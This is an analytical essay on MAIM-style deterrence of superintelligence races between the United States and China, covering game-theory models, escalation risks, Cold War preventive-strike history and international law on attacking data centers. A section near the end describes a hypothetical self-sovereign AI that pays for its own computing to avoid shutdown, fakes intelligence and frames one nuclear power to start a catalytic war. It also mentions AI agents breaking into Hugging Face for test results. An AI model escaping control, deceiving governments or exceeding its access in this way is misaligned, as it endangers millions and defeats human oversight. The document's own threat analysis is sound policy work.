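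Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that wants to survive races to build superintelligence. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and China's would either escape control or dominate the United States. The United States considers all of these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if it could count on stopping more than half of China's attempts, the risk from waiting would drop below 10 percent, and it would do better to hold back.

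The bleak and hopeful results fit together better than they seem to. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to finish gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c* for the extra danger. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, instead of 50 percent. Accelerating therefore gains a country:

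(0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent, so that accelerating gains 16. If the shared loss is below 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at the normal pace. If the loss is above 16, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race. Once its rival has accelerated, a country bears the shared loss whether or not it joins in, and joining in gains it 16. The catastrophe therefore cancels out of the country's decision here too, but only after restraint has broken down.

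Abraham and colleagues then model the race over many rounds, with some chance of a breakthrough in each. Cooperation requires each country to be able to detect cheating. It gets easier if the breakthrough is probably far off and ordinary, careful AI development pays well in the meantime, because a country that cheats would risk losing that income. A threat would therefore be most likely to work early, before either side thinks it is nearly finished.

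### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause for purely selfish reasons. In their model, a state that races and wins faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. Whether the state pauses depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race safely, compared with how much better winning would be than losing.

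For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds. A state will pause if its rival also pauses, provided the gap in value between losing and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. It will pause while its rival races only if that ratio is at least 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, above 8.9 both pause, and in between the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each state is less confident that racing would let it win.

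When one state is well ahead, the other may be the only one that races. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both sides behave alike, and the ratio is 2, the leader pauses even if the follower races. The follower races because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. A threat would then matter most against the weaker state, whereas the usual worry is that the stronger state, the United States, will race.

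Whether a government would pause depends heavily on how much worse it considers extinction than domination. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity by igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test. A government that agreed with Compton would easily pass the threshold for pausing, but one that saw domination as nearly as bad as extinction would not.

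Roussel and colleagues probably make a moratorium look easier than it would be. In their model, a state that pauses can still win the race, because pausing means developing more slowly and with full precautions. A state that joined a lasting ban would give up its chance of winning. They also assume that each of two states makes a single choice, and acknowledge that a longer game with more players might turn out differently.

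Unlike these models, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lets the players sabotage each other. In its simplest version, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has reason to sabotage the other, so both do. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons," repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds the accumulating risk of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. The simplest version is a warning for MAIM, because both states use sabotage as a routine policy rather than as a threat that keeps the peace.

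### What American and Chinese officials believe

Whether a threat deters a government depends on what that government believes, and there is little public evidence about that. American politicians do talk about racing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress in its 2024 report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. *Please don’t win the AI race* quotes President Trump as saying that America started the AI race and "is going to win it," and describes a common argument in Washington and the AI industry that losing would give Beijing control of the world order. A government that really believed this would resemble the frightened state in the model.

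A politician who talks about winning the AI race may mean market share or a general lead in technology. Katzke and Futerman observed in December 2024 that most American politicians wanted a broad advantage over China, and that the idea of a race to superintelligence had so far had little effect on military or industrial policy. Mazarr writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. That belief makes a desperate rush less likely, but it might also make them slow to take a Chinese threat seriously.

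According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, rather than an approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Delaney adds that influential people in China appear more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, China currently has little reason to rush to build superintelligence or to sabotage an American rush. The danger is that it could change its mind after an American breakthrough, when it would have little time to negotiate.

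Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts understand the stakes, and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert. This assumption is prudent for planning, but it isn't evidence that China's leaders agree with those analysts or would risk a war over AI.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about loss of control. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. They also use polls, but these measure public opinion, mostly in the United States, and a declaration of concern doesn't show whether a government fears catastrophe more than losing the AI race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on their paper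 from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, leaves open whether the conditions for a self-interested moratorium currently hold.

### How far to trust the 25 percent estimate

Delaney's estimate that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI combines the probabilities of three premises: that China fears an American superintelligence (70 percent), that attacks cause a six-month delay (60 percent) and that the United States retreats (60 percent).

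The first two figures imply only a 42 percent chance that Chinese attacks cause a six-month delay. If the United States accepted that estimate, the threat alone would not deter it in any case in the illustrative model, even if it treated a six-month delay as the end of its project.

Delaney treats the premises as "largely independent," but multiplying the figures doesn't require independence, because Delaney defines the second on the assumption that the first premise is true and the third on the assumption that both others are. The figures may not fully reflect those assumptions, though, since the same belief affects all three.

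If China attacks because it has become convinced that superintelligence would determine who dominates the world, the same evidence has probably convinced the United States too and made it less willing to stop. If that cut the chance that the United States backs down from 60 to 40 percent, the total would fall to about 17 percent. But Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response, so the attacks that do happen may come when China has good reason to expect the United States to yield. Raising that chance to 80 percent instead would bring the total to about 34 percent.

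Delaney gives reasons to expect either reaction. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance through AI, but hawks might portray a compromise as surrender. American officials might also dismiss the threat because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Much would depend on what China did with its own projects. If it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate. If it offered to slow down too, an American president could accept and say that the United States was slowing down for its own safety.

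## Would attacks on AI projects lead to a wider war?

An attack on an AI project could start a war that neither government wants. The attacker may intend only to delay the project, and the victim may retaliate only to discourage a second attack. How likely this is to escalate depends partly on why states fight over future threats.

### Why states may fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would have preferred. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon gave several reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one, including the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly later, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger, so the rival may choose to fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell later argued that the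 danger comes from large, fast shifts in power, because the rising state can't give up enough today to make up for what its rival expects to lose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100 now and 300 in the future. The winner of a war would take everything, but each side would lose 20 by fighting, so each expects 180 from a war. Both would prefer an even split, which gives each of them 200.

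Now suppose one of them is about to build superintelligence, after which its rival would have only a 10 percent chance of winning a war. From then on the rival could expect just 10 from fighting, and the leader would have no reason to offer it more. Even if the leader handed over the whole 100 today, the rival would end up with 110, which is less than it could expect from attacking at once.

A smaller shift would not cause a war. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, peace could be worth as much as 200 to it. The rival would also accept the larger shift peacefully if a war cost each side more than 100.

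In this example the shift in power happens on its own, but a government can choose whether to build superintelligence. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in 2014 that the threat of preventive war can discourage a state from building up its power, as long as the rival can see the buildup. The leader in the example gets 200 if it holds back, 180 if it builds and the rival attacks, and 340 if it builds and nobody notices in time. It will hold back only if it puts the chance of being caught and attacked above 87.5 percent. MAIM follows a similar logic, with something less destructive in place of war, and it too depends heavily on detection.

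A state could try to make its promises harder to break. Delaney suggests that the United States might train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits on itself. China would also need a way to check that the safeguard worked, even though the AI would be more capable than any inspector.

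He also points out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to crush its rivals. It could win any confrontation, but it might still lose trade, resources or a few cities in the process. That would reassure China only if China expected the risk of such losses to last.

*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, is more pessimistic. It gives two conditions for war between rational states, that the losses would not be overwhelming and that the states can't reach an enforceable agreement, and argues that AGI would make both more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that AGI could instead help countries make binding commitments. Even if it could, the most dangerous period might come before AGI exists, when a state is still deciding whether to let its rival finish building it.

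### When RAND expects the pressure to be greatest

Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios to assess whether AI could cause a war of this kind, and concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. RAND published their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

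It identifies four variables that affect the pressure to attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes them along with the study's main conclusions:

| Variable | What would increase the pressure |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage soon |
| How well an attack would work | The rival's project depends on a few vulnerable sites |
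| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can avoid a general war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger |

The third variable is a major reason why an attack on the United States or China is unlikely. A government might accept the first, second and fourth reasons and still choose to live with a stronger rival rather than risk a nuclear war. If AI spread slowly through armies and economies, the first reason would weaken too, because the country that was behind would have time to catch up.

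RAND also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know how valuable AGI is and might have better weapons, while a follower would be attacking a stronger opponent based on a forecast of that value. MAIM's proponents worry mainly about the follower attacking the leader. If RAND is right, the danger could continue after the leader builds AGI, because the leader might then attack the follower to keep it from catching up.

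Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which players run governments and tech companies competing to develop AI. Players who think their government is falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system. Because players don't have to live with the consequences, the game is better evidence that people think of attacking than that a real government would do it.

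Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its capabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another set of RAND exercises, in which participants advised the US government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to get it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

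Warning governments about superintelligence could make attacks more likely, because, as Clark notes, leaders who take the technology seriously are also the ones most likely to attack. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to a race should make China more aware of the dangers of racing, since China won't sabotage a project it isn't worried about. By RAND's account, raising China's awareness in this way could also make a preventive war more likely.

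Experts disagree about whether such a war would have a rational basis. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A state planning to disarm a nuclear rival could not test its plan under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. On this view, AI would not shift power enough to justify a war between nuclear states. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what decision makers believe. A government might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible.

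### Strikes that nuclear rivals considered and rejected

Governments have faced a similar choice when a hostile power was about to acquire nuclear weapons or had only a few. In three of the best-known cases, they decided not to attack.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, and some prominent people, including Bertrand Russell and General Leslie Groves, wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons.

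The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, and it knew little about where Soviet scientists were working. In 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that even a full atomic offensive would not force the Soviet Union to surrender or keep its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, four years after the first Soviet test actually took place.

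NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, rejected preventive war in April 1950. It repeated the military objection and added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. President Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The Soviet Union had already tested an atomic bomb, so the best time to attack had passed before the government decided.

In the early 1960s American officials considered how to stop China from getting the bomb. They discussed air strikes, sabotage by commandos from Taiwan, and joint action with Moscow. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest.

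A State Department study the following spring concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have good reason to be cautious. An attack would at best delay China's program, and American intelligence might not have found all the important sites. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later. Its core was uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected, so a raid on the suspected plutonium plant could have missed the material for the first bomb.

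The Soviet Union came closest to threatening such a strike openly. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a border island in March 1969, Moscow began hinting that it might attack China's nuclear sites. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb, but it had few weapons and no missile that could reach Moscow.

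Washington's answer was discouraging because President Nixon had decided that the United States should not let the Soviet Union crush China. A strike might have missed some of China's weapons and started a long war against an enormous army. China also agreed to border talks, which gave Moscow part of what it wanted. Historians still debate whether Soviet leaders seriously meant to attack.

The Soviet threat only partly worked. China resumed negotiations, but it kept its nuclear program and grew closer to the United States, and Nixon's 1972 visit confirmed the new relationship. The threat also nearly backfired. In October 1969, a Soviet delegation was due in Beijing for talks meant to calm the crisis. Chinese leaders feared that its arrival was cover for a surprise attack, so they left the capital and put their forces on alert.

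These cases suggest that nuclear or nearly nuclear rivals are hard to push into a preventive war. The would-be attackers doubted they could destroy everything that mattered, and feared retaliation elsewhere or by other means. American officials also decided they could live with a Chinese bomb. But a government that believed a rival was weeks away from superintelligence might not think it could live with that.

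Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. But they say a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think this would be most likely if the rival's systems were plainly going through an intelligence explosion.

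During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy rejected the air strike that his military chiefs recommended and chose a naval blockade. American planners did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. The crisis ended when Khrushchev withdrew the missiles and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. Defenders of MAIM can fairly cite this as a case in which a milder step left time for a deal. But the comparison is limited, because the blockade was public and both leaders knew who had ordered it.

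### Would a ladder keep the fight limited?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a state would start with covert sabotage and use missiles only if all milder measures failed. This depends on the victim recognizing a mild attack as mild.

A recent exercise gives some reason for doubt. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a private crisis simulation he helped organize with American and Chinese participants. The American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team saw its actions as preparations for combat.

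Cyberattacks are especially easy to misread. A country that finds foreign hackers in its power grid often can't tell whether they are gathering information, preparing a warning or about to start a war. If it also finds hackers from the same government in its military networks, it may assume that war is coming.

Undetected attacks create a different problem. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems, so that both sides expected to win. The attacker can't easily correct the victim's mistake, because revealing its access would let the victim remove it. Fearon's 1995 article treats this kind of private information as a cause of war, alongside the commitment problem.

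A limited attack can also look larger because of what it hits. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely integrated with economic and military power, so an attack on it might seem more escalatory than its planners intended. If the Pentagon planned operations in the same data center where an AI was being trained, an attack meant to stop the training could look like an attempt to blind American forces before a war. Building AI projects in remote places would protect civilians, but military and civilian work could still run on the same chips.

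Bombing is also a much bigger step than hacking. China's land-based missiles that can reach a data center in Tennessee were designed for nuclear warheads, and American radar can't detect what a warhead contains. Similarly, in the 2000s Congress refused to pay for conventional warheads on the Navy's Trident missiles, partly because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. China could use smuggled drones or explosives instead, but it would have to put people or weapons on American soil in advance, and the United States might discover them.

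### If only missiles remain

Some people who favor deterrence worry that better computer security would leave rivals with fewer options short of bombing. Delaney advises those who prefer MAIM to a race not to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can still hack a project has less reason to bomb it.

Whether this advice prevents wars depends on how often a rival that couldn't hack would turn to missiles. Suppose a rival would use cyber sabotage in 40 crises if it could, and 5 percent of those attacks would lead to war, for a total of two wars. If better security ruled out sabotage, and half of all missile strikes led to war, the better security would cause more wars only if the rival turned to missiles in more than four of the 40 crises.

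Nobody knows the real share, but the Cold War cases suggest that it could be small. American officials found no reliable covert way to stop the Soviet or Chinese bomb, and they accepted the bomb instead of attacking. If China would also choose not to attack over AI, strong cybersecurity would make war less likely. But China's threat of a missile strike would then deter nobody, and MAIM would provide little deterrence once cybersecurity kept hackers from sabotaging AI projects.

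RAND recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM's approach. It would make preventive attacks less attractive by investing in "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that AGI does not depend on a few critical sites and an attack is less likely to work. MAIM would leave the sites exposed, making an attack more likely to work, and would keep low-cost methods of attack available. This would probably lead to more attacks, most of them mild. Whether that is safer depends on how often a mild attack escalates.

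Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the danger of early or mistaken attacks to the AI race rather than to MAIM. They write that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and don't take cooperative measures. The measures they propose include agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation and tying each threat to a specific national security interest.

If governments agreed on a ladder of escalation, a victim would more easily recognize a mild attack as a warning. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, with rules to keep their warships and aircraft from colliding or seeming to attack. But those rules required both navies to avoid dangerous acts, whereas with an agreed ladder each government would know which hostile acts to expect.

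The word "unavoidable" is much harder to defend. RAND considered a race to AGI, including the fears that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, and still judged war unlikely. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race is dangerous without MAIM, that does not show that MAIM makes the race safer.

The two sides may also disagree about who started the fight. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. But if American data centers failed, the president would probably think China had struck first. If each government believes it is only responding, each will expect the other to stop and will think it still has the right to retaliate.

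A war could also start over something else and spread to AI projects. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney adds that once fighting over Taiwan began, attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish. Moving from mild sabotage to missile strikes would then hardly matter, because missiles would already be in use.

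### A weaker power with more reason to strike

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out countries that have less to lose from a fight over AI. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack a leading project because Russia, unlike China, can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country such as Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

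Stronger security therefore carries another risk, because it could remove the alternatives that make a weak power willing to wait. But leaving American projects vulnerable to China would leave them vulnerable to Russia too. Russia would have no AI industry of comparable value for the United States to sabotage in return, so only the fear of retaliation against something else would restrain it.

The United States might also blame the wrong country. If Russian hackers ruined an American training run during a dispute with China, China would be the obvious suspect, and Russia might welcome the confusion. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it. It may deter the project's owner, but a government that wanted to retaliate would have to choose a target without knowing who was responsible.

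Rendall and colleagues mention a danger that would develop more slowly. A weak nuclear state that is losing ground might let AI make launch decisions because it fears it would not have time to respond to a first strike. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, sometimes called "dead hand," to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. If a system like that were on alert during a fight over data centers, a mistaken signal would be much more dangerous.

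### Could an AI system provoke the war?

In nuclear strategy, a catalytic war is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party deliberately provokes. The third party usually hopes to gain something, sometimes just a crisis that brings in a powerful friend. In the 1980s, for example, South Africa planned to reveal its small nuclear arsenal in an emergency, hoping Western governments would intervene.

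In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda argues that the third party could be an AI system. He means "self-sovereign" AI, which earns or steals enough money to pay for its own computing and can keep running without human help. Such a system would be harder to shut down than one confined to a single company's data center.

The system would not need access to nuclear weapons. It could pay a militia to start violence along a disputed border, or fake messages between two governments during a crisis. In Panda's most detailed example, it spends years posing online as an independent expert on one country's missiles. Its reports are always right, so foreign intelligence agencies come to rely on them. Then, during a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the country has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base.

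In one of his scenarios, two nuclear powers are competing to regulate advanced AI, and their efforts threaten the computers that a self-sovereign system depends on. The system might benefit from setting them against each other, perhaps by launching a cyberattack on one and framing the other. Under MAIM, each government would already expect sabotage from the other, so the victim would readily believe the other was responsible. Even if investigators found the AI, a frightened government might conclude that its enemy controlled it.

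Panda presents this as a problem that could plausibly arise soon. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI systems can attack outsiders to reach a goal, but those agents were seeking test results and ran on their developer's computers. The system Panda describes would also have to support itself, plan over a long period and see some benefit in a crisis. A nuclear war would probably destroy much of the power and computing it needed, so a capable system would have reason to stop short of one. It could still misjudge how the two governments would react, as human leaders have.

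Some officials have begun to rehearse a related problem, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants acted as the president's senior security advisers and had to work out what such an attack meant for national security and recommend a response. In a real attack, advisers might first have to convince the president that no foreign government was behind it.

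## Would such attacks be lawful or morally justified?

Under current law, bombing another country's data center to stop an AI project would almost certainly be illegal. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against other states, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force to maintain or restore peace, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs." A state that claims self-defense must report its action to the Council, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the burden of justifying force falls on the state that uses it.

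### How close must the attack be?

Read literally, Article 51 allows self-defense only once a state is attacked. The United States and many other countries also accept self-defense against an imminent attack. The usual test comes from a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, calls this the prevailing standard for striking first. The danger must be imminent, peaceful alternatives must have run out, and the force used must be proportionate.

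Under a looser reading, the test is whether the strike comes in the "last window of opportunity" to stop an attack that would otherwise happen. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, says that Israel, Britain and Australia have advanced this reading. In *Airstrikes on Iran*, from the International Bar Association, the lawyer Federica D'Alessandra says that a last-window defense of the strikes on Iran would depend on whether Iran was assembling a nuclear weapon at the time.

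An attack on a half-finished training run would fail the *Caroline* test, since months of work may remain and the attacker could still negotiate. The looser reading fits better, because a rival may have no way to stop superintelligence once it exists. But that reading still requires that an armed attack would eventually follow, and a state that wants superintelligence may not intend to attack anyone. Michael Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman stress in Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026) that the ability to do harm is not enough. American nuclear weapons can reach any country, for example, but that alone gives nobody the right to bomb the United States.

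A strike to prevent loss of control is even harder to justify as self-defense, because an accident is not an armed attack. The nearest legal precedent is a pollution case, Trail Smelter, in which a tribunal in 1941 held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The tribunal ordered compensation and limits on the fumes. Those remedies would not help after a disaster that left no survivors, but the law has not made an exception allowing force to prevent one.

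The ban on threats is a more immediate problem for deterrence. According to Schmitt and his co-authors, a state's threat is unlawful if it is communicated to its target, coercive and credible, and if the threatened force would have no legal basis. A good deterrent needs the first three features, so a threat to bomb a data center is most clearly unlawful when it is most likely to work.

A treaty obtained by threatening sabotage or a preventive strike might also be void. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by unlawfully threatening or using force. The standard is strict, because the threat must leave the other side no meaningful choice. But MAIM's proponents hope that fear of sabotage will push governments to accept inspections, and a government that regretted signing could cite this rule.

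### From Osirak to Iran

After Israel bombed Osirak, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for it. The resolution called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of them, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined. The Council imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced few consequences for the violation.

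In 2026 the United States defended its war on Iran without claiming a general right to preventive force. In a letter published by the United Nations, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz called the strikes part of an "ongoing international armed conflict" and a defense of Israel. He argued that any judgment of the threat's imminence must account for Iran's conduct since 1979, and that peaceful measures had been exhausted.

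Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who had helped draft earlier letters of this kind, rejects each of these claims. It argues that the previous year's fighting had ended in a ceasefire, that old attacks do not create a permanent right to retaliate, and that Omani mediators had expected more talks the following week. It adds that the US government has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defense. The government's legal argument even for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was that Iraq had broken ceasefire terms set by the Security Council.

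Some lawyers defend the strikes on Iran. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that Israel's 2025 attack was a lawful response to an imminent attack. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) disputes the critics' view of imminence. These are minority positions that rely on Iran's hostility to Israel and its support for armed groups. China and the United States have no comparable record of attacks on each other in recent decades.

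Governments were much less critical of the strikes than the lawyers were. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that Canada and Australia supported the American action, while Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part and avoided calling it unlawful. On March 11 the Security Council demanded that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states, in a resolution that did not mention the American and Israeli strikes (AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026)). Thirteen members voted for it, and Russia and China abstained. That omission is weak evidence of what the members thought the law was, since the United States can veto any resolution.

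In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen ask whether states are reviving an old right of "self-preservation" that would not require an imminent attack. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* replies that the United States and Israel never proposed a rule that other countries could use too. MAIM avoids that objection because, under MAIM, China would also threaten American projects on the same terms. It is unclear, though, whether the United States would accept a legal rule that let China bomb an AI project in Tennessee.

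### When hacking counts as force

Spying on an AI company is generally not a use of force, and international law has no general ban on espionage. Sabotage is harder to classify. The *Tallinn Manual*, a nonbinding study by a group of international lawyers, classifies a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack that would count as one. In the first edition, the lawyers agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke machines, but they disagreed about whether it was an armed attack, which would have given Iran the right to defend itself by force.

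By this test, wrecking a power plant or overheating chips until they fail would probably be a use of force, but corrupting model weights probably would not, because it causes no physical damage. However, France and the Netherlands have said that severe nonphysical harm might qualify. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper, argued that the United States could respond militarily if a state crippled the New York Stock Exchange with computer viruses. Spoiling a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars would fall in this disputed area.

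Sabotage that falls short of force can still be illegal interference in another country. A state may take countermeasures, meaning otherwise unlawful acts short of force, against a country that has wronged it. These are little use here, because no general rule of international law forbids training a superintelligence. The best legal argument for covert sabotage is probably necessity, which can excuse a breach that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril." But a state can't plead necessity if it helped create the peril, and a government racing to build superintelligence itself would have trouble denying that it had.

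*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) mentions nonbinding UN norms from 2015 under which states should not damage infrastructure that serves the public. Shutting down a power plant that supplies both a data center and a city would go against these norms.

### Data centers as military targets

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict governs what each side may attack, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A data center can therefore be a lawful target even in an illegal war. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the building must contribute effectively to military action through its present or intended use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. The particular building has to serve the armed forces, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. Under the prevailing view, an attacker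 who is unsure must treat the building as civilian.

Iranian state television said the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. An attacker has to establish that role before striking. No public evidence shows that any military was using the sites, and the United States normally requires cloud companies to keep its data on American soil or at its own bases. Just Security's analysis concludes that the strikes were illegal if the sites had no military use, but that there is too little public information to tell whether they did. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is similarly cautious.

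Lawyers disagree about buildings that serve both civilians and soldiers. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, so an attacker need not weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must weigh that loss and, if feasible, use a narrower method, such as hacking only the military servers. On both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths outside the building, such as those of patients whose hospital loses its records. Inconvenience alone doesn't count, so the Gulf's banking outages would carry little legal weight. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, would prefer that data centers not be lawful targets at all.

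A data center training an AI to select bombing targets would meet the test. One training a general-purpose model for a private company might not, unless military use was planned and close to certain. Once the armed forces are running a model elsewhere, having trained it no longer makes a data center a target. Fear that the developer will lose control of its AI is irrelevant to the test, because an accident contributes nothing to anyone's military action.

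AI researchers are normally civilians, and it is unlawful to target them unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Hickey and colleagues warn that an enemy might claim that staff who refine models used to identify military targets are doing so. That argument applies only in war, so the assassinations on Delaney's version of the escalation ladder would be murder if carried out in peacetime.

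States also have a duty to protect their own civilians by keeping military work apart from civilian services where feasible. South Korea, for example, built a separate data center for its armed forces.

### What a treaty or the Security Council could authorize

The Security Council can act much earlier than a state defending itself, because it can declare an AI project a threat to peace and authorize its destruction without waiting for an imminent attack. In 2004 a UN panel on global threats recommended that states with good arguments for preventive force bring those arguments to the Council, since allowing one state to act alone would allow every state to.

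Security Council authorization requires nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council could approve a strike on a North Korean cluster, but the United States or China could veto a strike on its own. The Council responded to North Korea's nuclear tests with sanctions and has never authorized force in response to them. When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend collective action under the Uniting for Peace procedure. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* finds it plausible that this could support the use of force, but many lawyers doubt it.

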